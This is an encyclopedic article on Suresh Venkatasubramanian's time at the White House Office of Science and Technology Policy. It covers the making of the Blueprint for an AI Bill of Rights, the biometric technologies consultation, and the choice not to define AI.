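# Suresh Venkatasubramanian at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2021–2022

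## The post, the office and the dates

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, was assistant director for science and justice at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from 17 May 2021 to 15 August 2022. OSTP advises the president on science and technology and coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Venkatasubramanian spent much of his time there on what became the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (the Blueprint), a 73-page, non-binding document about how automated systems should treat people. OSTP published it on 4 October 2022, seven weeks after he left. He was also the contact for a public consultation on biometric technologies, and he worked on misinformation. Much of what is publicly known about the internal side of this work comes from his own interviews, which can be checked against other records only in places.

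### OSTP and its new division

Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon abolished the earlier White House arrangements for science advice. The law allows for a director, up to four associate directors and a chief technology officer, all of whom need Senate confirmation. Each administration may otherwise organise the office as it likes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023). The office had three divisions under President Trump and six policy teams under President Biden. In February 2023 every associate director post was vacant, and deputy directors or officials of similar rank, who do not need Senate confirmation, ran the teams.

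OSTP estimated its staff at 33 full-time posts in fiscal year 2022, but its October 2022 staff list had 136 names. The list was longer because OSTP also borrows civil servants from other agencies, fellows whose salaries often come from scientific societies, and academics from universities.

Science and Society was one of the six teams, and no earlier administration had one. Biden's transition team chose the sociologist Alondra Nelson to lead it in January 2021. Nelson argued at the announcement that it matters who takes part in developing technologies such as AI, according to VentureBeat's *Incoming White House science and technology leader on AI, diversity, and society* (2021). The White House later described her job as bringing social science, including attention to inequality, explicitly into federal science policy. The team's remit included scientific integrity inside government, participation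 in science and engineering, research security, and fair access to new technologies. The chief technology officer's team at OSTP also worked on AI, and included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office. The Blueprint came out of Nelson's team, as Axios' *AI chatbots provide inaccurate election information, Former OSTP director warns* (2024) noted, which probably helps explain why it is about civil rights more than technical leadership. Nelson told a meeting of criminal defence lawyers in May 2022 that she had come to OSTP partly to "uplift civil rights and democratic values" (Nelson (2022), in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson*).

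Eric Lander, a geneticist, was both director of OSTP and the president's science adviser. He was the first person in those roles to sit in the cabinet, according to Thomas (2022), in *Science adviser Eric Lander resigns over verbal abuse of staff*. Nelson, as deputy director, ranked below Lander and ran a division. Venkatasubramanian, as an assistant director, ranked lower still, at least two levels below Lander. The title sounds grander than it is, because OSTP has many assistant directors, each a specialist in a subject. In a staff list from OSTP (2023), the surnames beginning with P alone include assistant directors for climate resilience, ecosystem services, environmental health and environmental justice.

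### From algorithms to fairness

Venkatasubramanian began in algorithms and computational geometry, the study of efficient procedures for geometric problems, and later moved into data mining and machine learning. *Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, a biographical note from the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, records that he won a National Science Foundation award for work on the geometry of probability while an assistant professor at the University of Utah, and a 2017 prize for earlier work on privacy. His research then turned to algorithmic fairness, which studies how automated decisions come to treat some groups worse than others and how to correct this. In Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022), he said he had worked on the subject for almost a decade.

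Venkatasubramanian sat on the board of the American Civil Liberties Union in Utah from 2017 to 2021. He also served on research advisory councils for New York City's "Failure to Appear" tool and for the First Judicial District of Pennsylvania, and on a Utah commission on privacy and discrimination. In 2021 he was moving from Utah to Brown University. On 17 May that year he announced the White House appointment on his blog, the Geomblog, and said he would advise on fairness and bias in technology.

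### The portfolio

The Blueprint had its public beginning in an opinion article. In October 2021 Lander and Nelson (2021), in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, argued in the magazine WIRED that the country needed protection from powerful technologies, much as the original Bill of Rights had protected it from a powerful government. Their cases were concrete: face recognition that led to wrongful arrests, hiring tools that rejected qualified applicants who did not resemble existing staff, and health algorithms that underrated kidney disease in African Americans and so kept some from transplants. They floated four possible rights:

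- to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects one's civil rights or civil liberties;
- to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy, bias and representative training data;
- to be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, at work and in the community;
- to have meaningful recourse if an algorithm does harm.

They also wrote that the government might enforce such rights by refusing to buy products that violated them, requiring federal contractors to comply, or adopting new laws and regulations. They said OSTP would develop the bill of rights "in the coming months", and they opened the biometrics consultation the same day. In an interview with Hendrix (2022), *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Venkatasubramanian later called the article the plan and the Blueprint its result. He credited the article to Nelson alone, although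 Lander's name comes first on it. New America's *Creating a Bill of Rights for Automated Society*, the page for an event about the project, lists Venkatasubramanian as co-host for OSTP.

Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the other part of the portfolio was misinformation, "a way harder problem". Government emails from the summer of 2021, which the campaign group America First Legal (2024) obtained through litigation, confirm that he had some connection with the subject early on. National Security Council staff put both Nelson and Venkatasubramanian on the invitation list for a 6 July meeting of an interagency committee on "information integrity and resilience", and a week later included them on an email about a possible research working group. The emails show only that he was invited, and the organisers of the July meeting wanted officials of assistant secretary rank or above, so he may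 well not have attended.

A firmer record, the conference programme in ACSAC's *NITRD Panel* (2021), dates from 10 December 2021. It lists Venkatasubramanian, under his full OSTP title, on a panel about federal research into information integrity, with officials from the National Science Foundation and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A working group on the same subject had formed that year under NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Its co-chairs came from the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA, though Bernard (2023), in *Inside the White House Roadmap for Information Integrity Research*, placed the group under OSTP.

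The group's main product, the National Science and Technology Council's *Roadmap for Researchers on Priorities Related to Information Integrity Research and Development* (2022), appeared on 30 December 2022, four and a half months after Venkatasubramanian left. It lays out six research priorities, including measuring how information spreads and testing safeguards that help people judge it. Its preface disclaims any recommendation about laws and stresses free speech. It is unclear how much Venkatasubramanian contributed to the roadmap, but its caution fits what Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution fellow, said in the same Hendrix interview. He said that the government has no misinformation department, that there is little to build on, and that the subject raises questions of speech. For hiring or lending, by contrast, agencies already had discrimination law to work with.

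OSTP also worked on police and courts, an area that the word "justice" in the title might suggest. The project's public events included one on the criminal justice system on 16 November 2021, moderated by Chiraag Bains, a White House official for racial justice (EPIC's *Bill of Rights for an Automated Society*, 2021). President Biden signed an order on policing six months later (Biden (2022), in *Executive Order 14074*), and OSTP was taking comments to help carry it out in March 2023, according to the privacy group EPIC's page *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. Venkatasubramanian had left seven months earlier, and none of these records shows that he had a part in the order.

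He did give an opinion when Hendrix asked which sectors worried him, picking out law enforcement as an area with well-known problems and very little governance. One of his examples was software that separates the DNA of several people in a mixed sample. He said investigators often use such tools before a case reaches court, so the tools escape the scrutiny that evidence at trial would get. "Justice" may have meant civil rights in general, which would describe the Blueprint well enough.

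### A change of director halfway through

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2021 | Venkatasubramanian joins OSTP | His blog |
| 2 June 2021 | Lander takes the oath as director | Thomas |
| 8 October 2021 | WIRED publishes the bill of rights article | Lander and Nelson |
| 7 February 2022 | Lander resigns | Thomas |
| 18 February 2022 | Nelson begins performing the director's duties, with Francis Collins as acting science adviser | White House |
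| 15 August 2022 | Venkatasubramanian's appointment ends | The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science* |
| 22 September 2022 | The Senate confirms Arati Prabhakar as director | Congressional Research Service |
| 4 October 2022 | OSTP publishes the Blueprint | Brown University |

Venkatasubramanian arrived two weeks before Lander formally took charge and left six months after him. A complaint from Rachel Wallace, an OSTP lawyer whom Lander had demoted from general counsel, led to his resignation. The White House opened an investigation in the autumn of 2021 and found credible evidence that Lander had broken its "Safe and Respectful Workplace Policy", according to WBUR's *Former Broad Director Eric Lander resigns as White House science adviser* (2022). Thomas adds that investigators heard he had spoken to several women in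 a demeaning way in front of colleagues. At first the White House ordered only training for the staff and more meetings between Lander and his subordinates. He resigned on the day Politico published the story, for which 14 current and former staff members had described their experiences.

Biden then split Lander's two roles. Nelson took over running OSTP, and Collins, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, became acting science adviser.

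Nothing on record shows that this change slowed or redirected the Blueprint. A White House statement in the week of the handover listed "a people's Bill of Rights for automated technologies" among OSTP's priorities under Nelson, and Nelson repeated the phrase in a message to staff. Reporters at the time recorded other concerns. KFF Health News' *Top Science Adviser's Resignation Shakes Up Biden Health Initiatives* reported fears for cancer research, pandemic preparedness, a new biomedical agency and the search for a biomedical research chief. E&E News' *Meet the climate and energy wonks in Biden's embattled science office* described low morale and staff turnover at OSTP but found that the climate and energy teams had continued their work.

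The change of director may still have slowed the project. From February the project's leading advocate had a whole office to run, and a document promised for "the coming months" took a year. In the Hendrix interview, Venkatasubramanian said that year was spent consulting the public and making other agencies comfortable with the text. He did not mention the change of director.

### The five principles and who wrote them

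The Blueprint rests on five principles, which Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, set out in the announcement of 4 October 2022. In plain words:

1. *Safe and effective systems*: an automated system should work, and it should not endanger people.
2. *Algorithmic discrimination protections*: algorithms should not discriminate, and those who design and use them should do so equitably.
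3. *Data privacy*: systems should have built-in protection against abusive data practices, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
4. *Notice and explanation*: people should know when an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them.
5. *Human alternatives, consideration and fallback*: people should be able to opt out where appropriate and to reach a person who can quickly put problems right.

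All four rights from the WIRED article are recognisable in the Blueprint. The right to audited AI became the first two principles, and freedom from surveillance was broadened into data privacy. The enforcement measures that Lander and Nelson had listed did not become obligations.

Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that "a whole team of us" had worked on the Blueprint, and the EEOC's note describes him as having "helped co-author" it. The opening page of OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) lists the office as publisher. Newspaper shorthand sometimes makes it sound like one professor's work, as in the Brown Daily Herald's subheading, which had his appointment ending "with creation of AI Bill of Rights".

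Nelson signed the announcement with Sorelle Friedler, assistant director for data and democracy, and Ami Fields-Meyer, the division's chief of staff. They wrote that "we led a year-long process" to develop the framework. Friedler also gave the opening remarks at a public discussion of the document that December, according to the transcript in the Brookings Institution's *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Venkatasubramanian, by then back at Brown, did not sign the announcement, though he returned to Washington for the ceremony. Sources connect four people by name with making the Blueprint, but there is no public record of who drafted which part.

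## The public consultation on biometric technologies

On 8 October 2021, the day the bill of rights article appeared, OSTP published a request for information (RFI) on biometric technologies. In an RFI, a federal body asks anyone interested for evidence and views, without proposing a rule. Respondents had until 15 January 2022 to email up to ten pages, and Venkatasubramanian was the contact for questions.

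In the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Public and Private Sector Uses* (2021), officials wrote that attention and legislation had so far centred on facial recognition that identifies people, in policing and elsewhere. They wanted to hear about other uses too:

- in hiring, software that analyses applicants' faces or voices to judge trustworthiness and competence;
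- in schools, tools that track pupils' attention or watch them during online exams;
- in health care, analysis of gait, voice or heart rate, for example during recovery from a stroke;
- in advertising, systems that read shoppers' reactions to a display;
- in housing, workplaces and public benefits, facial recognition that controls who gets access.

Several of these do not involve identifying anyone. An employer who scores a recorded interview already knows the applicant's name. The applicant's worry is whether the score means anything, which a debate about police cameras would not address.

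### What counted as biometric

OSTP defined biometric information as "any measurements or derived data" of a person's physical characteristics, such as fingerprints or DNA, or behavioural ones, such as gait or voice. It was especially interested in the use of this information for recognition and inference. Recognition means checking a claimed identity or finding out who someone is, even for everyone in a crowd. Inference means estimating a mental or emotional state, such as attention, fatigue, stress or fear. OSTP called any system that used biometric information for either purpose a biometric technology.

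The technical standard is narrower. ISO/IEC (2017), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, covers biometric concepts "pertaining to recognition of human beings", and the next edition, ISO/IEC (2022), keeps that scope.

| Use | OSTP's notice | ISO/IEC scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone by face | Inside, as recognition | Inside |
| Confirming a bank login by typing rhythm | Inside, as recognition | Inside |
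| Judging mood from typing | Inside, as inference | Outside |
| Scoring a job applicant's voice for trustworthiness | Among OSTP's examples, but a poor fit with its definition of inference | Outside |
| Checking a photograph of skin for disease | Biometric information, but neither recognition nor inference of a mental state | Outside |

Typing illustrates the difference best, because the same data can be used for either purpose. The voice example shows a gap in OSTP's wording. The background text refers to inferring "emotion, disposition, character, or intent", but the definition of inference mentions only cognitive and emotional states, and trustworthiness is arguably neither.

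OSTP then asked for information under six topics:

1. how organisations use biometric information, or plan to, and whom this affects;
2. how developers test that a system is scientifically valid, with error rates and details of the measurements;
3. security, including leaks and attempts to fool a system;
4. harms, whether demonstrated or potential;
5. benefits, on the same terms;
6. governance, from consultation and audits to the use of biometric evidence in court.

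The consultation covered doubtful science under both harms and validation. The problem matters most for inference, because a tester can check a face match against the person's real identity but has nothing equally firm to check a judgment of an applicant's trustworthiness against.

### The dispute over the definition

Some respondents objected that OSTP had ignored an existing definition. MITRE (2022), a not-for-profit company that runs federally funded research centres, argued that the notice conflated identifying people, inferring emotion or intent, and the medical practice of calling any biological data "biometrics". Each has its own history, uses and risks, so an analysis that is right for one may be wrong for another. MITRE expected this to "complicate policy analyses, and likely lead to incorrect policy decisions".

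The objection was awkward for OSTP because the older definition had come from the White House. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research across agencies, wrote a glossary of biometric terms. The subcommittee's parent committees told federal bodies to follow the glossary. According to MITRE, most agencies had done so for fifteen years, and the glossary later contributed to the international standard. Duane Blackburn, the contact for MITRE's submission, had spent eight years at OSTP, where his duties included coordinating federal work on biometrics.

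Blackburn repeated the criticism in FedScoop's *MITRE*, adding that unlocking a phone is "significantly different" from police use of biometrics to identify a criminal. The two uses do differ, but both are recognition, so the narrower definition would not distinguish between them either.

Businesses made similar complaints. The Software & Information Industry Association worried that including "derived data" would cause confusion, according to Biometric Update's *Industry, civil society weigh in on biometrics policy*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in *US Chamber RFI Response Biometric Technologies* (2022) that the notice did not fully define "biometric technologies". OSTP had defined the term in a sentence, though the gap over trustworthiness gives the Chamber some support.

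The definition of "biometric" had legal consequences. The Future of Privacy Forum's *When is a Biometric No Longer a Biometric?* explains that most state biometric privacy laws cover only data used to identify people, and that many companies have built their procedures around that limit. Illinois also lets individuals sue. Companies feared that a wider definition would subject camera autofocus and head counts in shops to rules meant for fingerprints. Many academics and civil society groups wanted the wider definition. They argued that tools that read emotions can discriminate without identifying anyone, and that outward signs don't reliably show what a person feels.

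Venkatasubramanian answered the critics in the October 2022 interview with Hendrix. He recalled "a lot of pushback" from people who said the exercise was illegitimate because OSTP had not used their definition. He replied that people fight over definitions because they have a stake in them, and that government should look at the effect on people. The Blueprint took the same view of defining AI.

This answer is more convincing against companies that sell biometric systems than against MITRE, which does not make or sell them. It also does not refute MITRE's practical point that a test designed for fingerprint matching will not work for mood detection. But the criticism would be stronger against a regulation than against a request for evidence. OSTP could ask about both kinds of tool and sort the answers afterwards, and its notice did list recognition and inference separately.

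### Who was heard

OSTP held two online listening sessions, on the afternoon of 18 November and the evening of 29 November 2021. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, ran the sessions and summarised both the spoken and the written comments. Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues published the summary in March 2022 as *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP’s Request for Information*.

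Speakers had two minutes per turn, and 53 people made 74 comments, for a total of about two and a half hours of testimony. The written round brought 130 submissions totaling more than 1,000 pages.

| Sector | Attended a session | Spoke | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 71 | 10 | 47 |
| Civil society, non-profit and advocacy groups | 54 | 28 | 38 |
| Academia | 31 | 7 | 26 |
| Private citizens or unaffiliated | 25 | 4 | 12 |
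| Government | 14 | 1 | 6 |
| Labour unions | no separate count | no separate count | 1 |
| Media | 3 | 0 | no separate count |
| Other | 27 | 3 | no separate count |
| Total | 225 | 53 | 130 |

The sectors are only roughly comparable, because people at the sessions chose their own category while the institute's staff classified the written submissions. The attendance figure is also uncertain. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy later wrote that the sessions drew "upwards of 300 participants", but it did not explain the number, which may double-count people who attended both sessions.

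Industry made up 32 per cent of the audience but only 19 per cent of the speakers, while civil society made up 24 per cent of the audience and 53 per cent of the speakers. One in seven industry attendees spoke, compared with just over half of those from civil society. Companies may have preferred to send a carefully drafted letter rather than speak in public for two minutes.

Industry sent the largest share of the written submissions, 36 per cent, compared with 29 per cent from non-profits. Non-profits and academics together sent 64 submissions, more than industry's 47. Only 13 of the 53 people who spoke at the sessions also commented in writing, so OSTP would not have heard from the other 40, at least in their own words, if it had relied on written submissions alone.

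OSTP had said it especially wanted to hear from communities affected by these technologies, but few people took part as affected individuals. Four private citizens spoke, twelve unaffiliated respondents wrote, and the Teamsters were the only labour union to write. The views of tenants, pupils, benefit claimants and defendants probably reached OSTP mostly through organisations that spoke for them.

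### Agreement, and the argument over bans

Respondents disagreed over definitions but agreed on several other points. Olszewski and colleagues found wide support for testing a whole system, including the people who operate it, and not just its algorithm. Both civil liberties advocates and vendors stressed informed consent. Many respondents wanted people to know when a system was in use and a human to be involved in any decision that affected someone's welfare. Respondents of all kinds also asked for rules about well-defined uses rather than whole technologies. This request was fairly close to Venkatasubramanian's emphasis on impact, though some who made it disliked his definition.

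Both sides of the debate about accuracy cited the same tests of facial recognition algorithms by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many respondents pointed out that the best algorithms are up to 99.97 per cent accurate, with negligible differences between demographic groups. Others cited the same NIST reports as evidence that the worst algorithms do far worse on Black, Asian and Native American faces, and on women, children and the elderly. Both claims can be true because they describe different algorithms, so a buyer needs to know which algorithm a product uses and how it performs in poor light or with a badly placed camera.

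The scientific case for inference was weaker. Olszewski and colleagues wrote that respondents consistently described tools for judging emotion or behaviour as unreliable and discriminatory. But their chapter on benefits includes praise for software that analyses pupils' faces to measure engagement in class, so the consensus was not complete.

Respondents disagreed most about bans. The synopsis lists sixteen proposed bans and moratoria, ranging from a ban on voice profiling for marketing to a halt on all police use of biometrics, or on all federal use while the systems remain biased. Opponents argued that bans stifle innovation and prevent regulators from working out suitable rules. Some proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a use under supervision.

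In the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's submission, *U.S. Government must adopt moratorium on mandatory use of biometric technologies* (2022), experts from New York University and Temple University urged OSTP to begin by "immediately imposing a moratorium" on compulsory biometrics in health care, welfare and education. OSTP had no power to impose one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's submission instead asked policymakers not to support "overly burdensome regulatory regimes, such as moratoriums or blanket prohibitions".

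The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests. The university experts objected to systems that people cannot refuse, while many of the Chamber's favourite examples, such as checkout-free shops and faster airport queues, were services that customers choose to use. The two sides would disagree about a benefits office that requires a face scan, or a university that requires one for an exam.

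The respondents also chose which questions to answer. The Chamber concentrated on benefits and governance. *RFI Response* (Renieris and Lee, 2022), a letter from two academics at Notre Dame, also covered two of the six topics, and Biometric Update described it as a litany of potential problems.

The synopsis reports the submitters' claims without checking any of them. It leaves out their names to avoid seeming to favour anyone, and mostly uses "many" or "several" instead of giving counts. It is short and, by its own account, no substitute for the original responses, which OSTP posted online. The synopsis is a good guide to the range of opinion among people who cared enough to respond, but it cannot show what the wider public thought or how often the reported harms occur.

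### Panels and private meetings

Biometrics was only part of the outreach. OSTP also held six online panels with outside partners, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *OSTP Announces Public Events in November to Engage the American Public* (2021) gives the dates:

- consumer rights, 15 November;
- criminal justice, 16 November;
- equal opportunities and civil justice, 17 November;
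- AI and democratic values, 18 November;
- social welfare, 18 November;
- health care, 23 November.

The appendix to the Blueprint, which Nelson and colleagues announced the following year, also lists six panels. According to the appendix, Venkatasubramanian and Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center welcomed the audience to the criminal justice panel. New America, OSTP's partner for the panel on social welfare, lists Venkatasubramanian as a co-host. Other federal officials moderated all six panels, although Hendrix suggested in the interview that Venkatasubramanian had moderated some of the discussions.

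At the criminal justice panel, speakers worried that people defer to automated systems even when the systems are wrong. Several said that transparency alone does not produce accountability, and the panel favoured paying community members for advice before anyone builds a tool. The social welfare panel included the chief executive of ID.me, an identity-checking company, and a legal aid lawyer from Philadelphia. Its panellists warned that technology can save an agency work by shifting it onto the people who claim benefits.

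OSTP also met privately with more than fifty organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, the Innocence Project and the Warehouse Worker Resource Center. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the one-to-one conversations had included "an amazing group of high school kids" who campaigned on these issues. He did not name them, but they were probably from Encode Justice, a youth-led group on OSTP's list.

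### From the submissions to the Blueprint

The Blueprint deals with biometrics mainly in its chapter on data privacy and does not define the term. It lists "biometric data" and "behavioral data" as separate examples of sensitive data, whereas the 2021 notice had included behaviour such as gait in biometrics. The distinction matters less in the Blueprint because both kinds of data qualify for the same extra protection.

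Much of the chapter resembles what respondents had asked for. It recommends that consent cover a specific use, period and set of entities, and that people be able to withdraw it and have their data deleted. It also recommends against continuous surveillance in workplaces and public schools, and against tracking voting, speech or peaceful assembly in a way that limits those rights. Even Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had suggested banning the use of the technology to target constitutionally protected activities, according to Biometric Update.

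The Chamber had praised remote exam supervision as a convenience for students, but the Blueprint lists it among the problem cases because the software may flag disabled students as cheats. For emotion detection, which some campaigners wanted banned, the Blueprint offers a weaker safeguard. Where the science behind a use is not well established, that use may count as an experiment on human subjects and need special review.

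The Blueprint contains no moratorium of its own on biometrics, and as a non-binding paper it could not have imposed one. Its opening disclaimer leaves lawful police and national security work untouched. Neither the lack of a moratorium nor the disclaimer should be credited to industry's letters.

OSTP wrote that the people it consulted "played a central role in shaping" the document. This is hard to confirm for biometrics, because the privacy chapter names no respondent in its text and many of the shared ideas are older than the consultation. Lander and Nelson proposed freedom from pervasive surveillance on the day the RFI came out. The Blueprint also says it draws on principles for handling personal data that date back to a 1973 government report.

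A specific case that appears in both a submission and the Blueprint is better evidence of influence than a shared general principle. The New York Civil Liberties Union's submission discussed Lockport, a city in New York State where a school board had planned to use facial recognition on pupils. The Blueprint describes the same case as an example of a state stepping in to protect privacy. But New York's legislature had already responded with a temporary ban, so OSTP's staff could easily have known about Lockport without the letter. Dated drafts of the chapter would be stronger evidence because they would show which passages changed after the comments arrived.

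## Writing the Blueprint inside government

While the public sent in comments, OSTP was working through the text with the rest of the government. Venkatasubramanian described this work to Hendrix in October 2022, a week after the Blueprint came out. Colleagues have confirmed little of his account beyond his reasoning about which systems the document should cover, and nobody else seems to have spoken publicly about the disagreements among officials.

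### Drafting with the agencies

Venkatasubramanian said OSTP staff talked to agencies "literally across the board", including officials who ran AI systems and officials who wrote rules for them. They asked what each agency was already doing, what worried it and what it wanted the document to emphasise. Some of the answers went into a fact sheet on agency actions released with the Blueprint.

Agencies also tried out pieces of the text while OSTP was still writing it. Venkatasubramanian called this "dogfooding", a term he got from Google that means using your own product before asking others to use it. Staff would take an idea from the draft to an agency and see whether it made sense for a problem the agency was working on. He did not name any of the agencies or identify any passage that changed as a result. He described the trials as first checks, not proof that the guidance would work in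 every sector.

All this took time, as did making other agencies comfortable with the text. Some colleagues had disliked the tone from the start. Venkatasubramanian recalled being asked, "why are you being so negative?" He answered that safety belts do not make cars worse, and that they let people drive faster. He didn't say who had complained or whether OSTP softened anything. The foreword praises automated systems for helping farmers and identifying diseases, but a White House paper on technology would probably have included such praise even without the complaints.

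Officials also argued about the title. Venkatasubramanian joked that there had been "one or two discussions" about it. Lander and Nelson had used the phrase "bill of rights" in public a year earlier, so dropping it would have been awkward. The final title kept the phrase and added "Blueprint" in front.

In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green 2026), Nelson mostly recalls the public side of the work. Everyone on the team kept two hours free each Tuesday to talk to anybody who asked, and the callers included company staff, academics, rabbis and high school students. Nelson wanted a document without jargon, partly because she had watched officials explain the Covid vaccines badly. She said the team held these office hours for "not quite a year" before it had a draft. That would leave agencies little time to review a full text, so they probably saw separate ideas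 before a complete draft existed, which fits Venkatasubramanian's description.

Friedler, who signed the announcement with Nelson, said at the Brookings Institution in December 2022 that the document was long because businesses, engineers and policymakers had asked for practical help. OSTP responded with the technical companion, which takes up most of the 73 pages and gives concrete steps for each principle.

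Lynne Parker's account of the Blueprint would be useful because she led the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, the other part of OSTP that dealt with AI. She does not appear to have given one publicly, though she spoke of her hopes for nonpartisan science in FedScoop's *Outgoing White House AI chief*.

### What OSTP could not do

OSTP makes no laws or regulations, and its staff could not talk freely to the people who do. "We have to have lawyers present the whole time," Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix, giving the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as an example. He did not explain why, but Congress set up the FTC as an independent commission, so a White House official who discusses a case or a planned rule with its staff can appear to be interfering.

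Venkatasubramanian said in Emerson Collective's 2023 podcast *Technically Optimistic* that the most the White House could have produced on its own was an executive order, which the next president could cancel. A law would have lasted longer, but he thought the project might never have finished if OSTP had held out for one. The law firm Arnold & Porter similarly guessed in *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that the administration had foreseen trouble getting a bill through the next Congress.

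Any enforcement would therefore have to come from agencies using their own legal powers, which differ widely. Venkatasubramanian gave hiring as an example of a field that government understood fairly well, but even there the powers are split. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces workplace discrimination law. Engler, the Brookings fellow who joined the interview, said that if an employer rejected applicants because of scores from software it bought from a company such as HireVue, the EEOC could pursue the employer but not HireVue. He added that the EEOC could not collect data from the market as the FTC can, for instance from payment companies like Venmo.

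Venkatasubramanian pointed to another route through the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, in the Department of Labor, which can issue hiring guidelines for any company that holds federal contracts. The EEOC has to deal with a biased product one employer at a time, while the contracts office can address many employers at once, though only those that sell to the government. General advice to "test hiring software for bias" doesn't specify who must do the testing or who can require it.

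They were describing the law as it stood in 2022. Two years later, a federal judge in California let a discrimination claim against the software vendor Workday go ahead on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The EEOC supported the claim. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1965 executive order that gave the contracts office much of its authority.

### Why the Blueprint does not define AI

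OSTP chose not to define AI. Venkatasubramanian called this "a key point for us" and had given a presentation inside government about the history of the term.

His argument begins with the label "AI", which people use or avoid as it suits them. Researchers in computer vision and machine learning once avoided the term because it had a bad reputation, and companies later applied it widely. He thought that academics broadly agreed on what their field was, but that outside universities the term's meaning depended on who was asking and who was answering. For example, a vendor can sell logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, as AI, while an agency that wants to avoid discussing its use of the same method can decline to call it that.

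A recent Trump executive order had told civilian agencies to list their uses of AI. In Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, Engler found that almost every department gave only its own name, the system's name and a description. Venkatasubramanian agreed that the exercise had failed. He said this was because large agencies often do not know what their lower levels are running, the questions were too basic, and the word "AI" gave people an excuse to leave systems out.

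Venkatasubramanian argued that the harm a system does doesn't depend on whether it is called AI. He told Brown University that a spreadsheet score that keeps someone in jail before trial is as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same, while a deep-learning model that improves crop yields is "amazing and wonderful". Engler made the same point about mortgages, car loans and property valuation, where people use fairly simple models to make decisions that matter enormously.

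Venkatasubramanian concluded that if government cares about the harm, it should decide what a policy covers by asking whose rights, opportunities or access a system affects. Friedler gave the same reason at Brookings two months later, adding that technical choices change too fast to base a policy on. In October, Venkatasubramanian had told Hendrix that the meaning of "AI" might shift by November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

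The spreadsheet example proves a little less than he wanted, because a definition of AI can be broad enough to include it. The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024) argued that policies on AI should define the term, and its own definition included simple machine-learned regressions and any spreadsheet that automatically calculates a risk score to guide decisions. That definition would cover the same system by the opposite method to his. But a broad definition can't prevent arguments over the label, since every agency or company still has to decide whether to admit that its tool is AI.

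### The two-part test

The Blueprint, which Nelson and colleagues announced, applies to automated systems that have the potential to "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services.

"Automated system" covers any software or process that uses computation, even for part of the work, to determine outcomes, aid decisions, inform policy, collect data or otherwise interact with people. It excludes "passive computing infrastructure" such as web hosting and data storage. The second part covers civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; equal opportunities in areas such as education, housing, credit and jobs; and services such as health care and government benefits.

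Venkatasubramanian's two examples, with two variations, come out like this:

| System | Automated? | Potential for a meaningful effect? | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet score that keeps a defendant in jail before trial | Yes, it aids a decision | Yes, on liberty | Yes |
| Deep-learning model that helps a farm raise its yields | Yes | Not from the yields alone | No |
| The same crop model, when a bank uses it to refuse farmers loans | Yes | Yes, on credit | Yes |
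| Web hosting for the bank's site | No, passive infrastructure | Does not arise | No |

The crop model moves in and out of scope without any change to its code. Venkatasubramanian said this confused people who expected a list of good technologies and a list of bad ones. Useful systems can also be in scope, such as accurate software for diagnosing disease. The five principles apply to that software because it affects access to health care, but the Blueprint calls only for measures in proportion to the possible harm.

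### Too vague to follow?

Business groups wanted a more precise definition of "automated system". Two weeks after publication, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the definition "extremely broad" in its *Letter to Director Prabhakar* (2022). It objected to the words "include, but are not limited to", which it said created needless uncertainty, and feared that the wording would make it harder to agree on terms with allied countries.

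The Chamber criticized the first part of the test, but "meaningfully" in the second part is harder to define. A program that draws up a school timetable may determine which pupils can take physics, and the Blueprint gives no threshold for deciding whether that is a meaningful effect on access to education. It includes an appendix of examples and says that particular sectors will probably need their own guidance. Engler thought this was the clever part because a housing or health regulator can work out which automated decisions matter in its own field, and nobody has to write a definition for all of them.

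The test's vagueness does companies little harm while the Blueprint is voluntary, but it would do more if a legislature copied the test into law. Venkatasubramanian said on the podcast that he had always hoped lawmakers would borrow from the text.

The European Union, by contrast, tried to define AI in its AI Act. In October 2022, after more than a year of debate, the draft still had no final definition, and Venkatasubramanian called the attempt "a big mistake" that would tie the EU in knots. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, defines an AI system roughly as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the definition might well not cover the jail spreadsheet. The European Commission's non-binding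 guidelines on the definition, issued in February 2025, exclude some uses of logistic regression.

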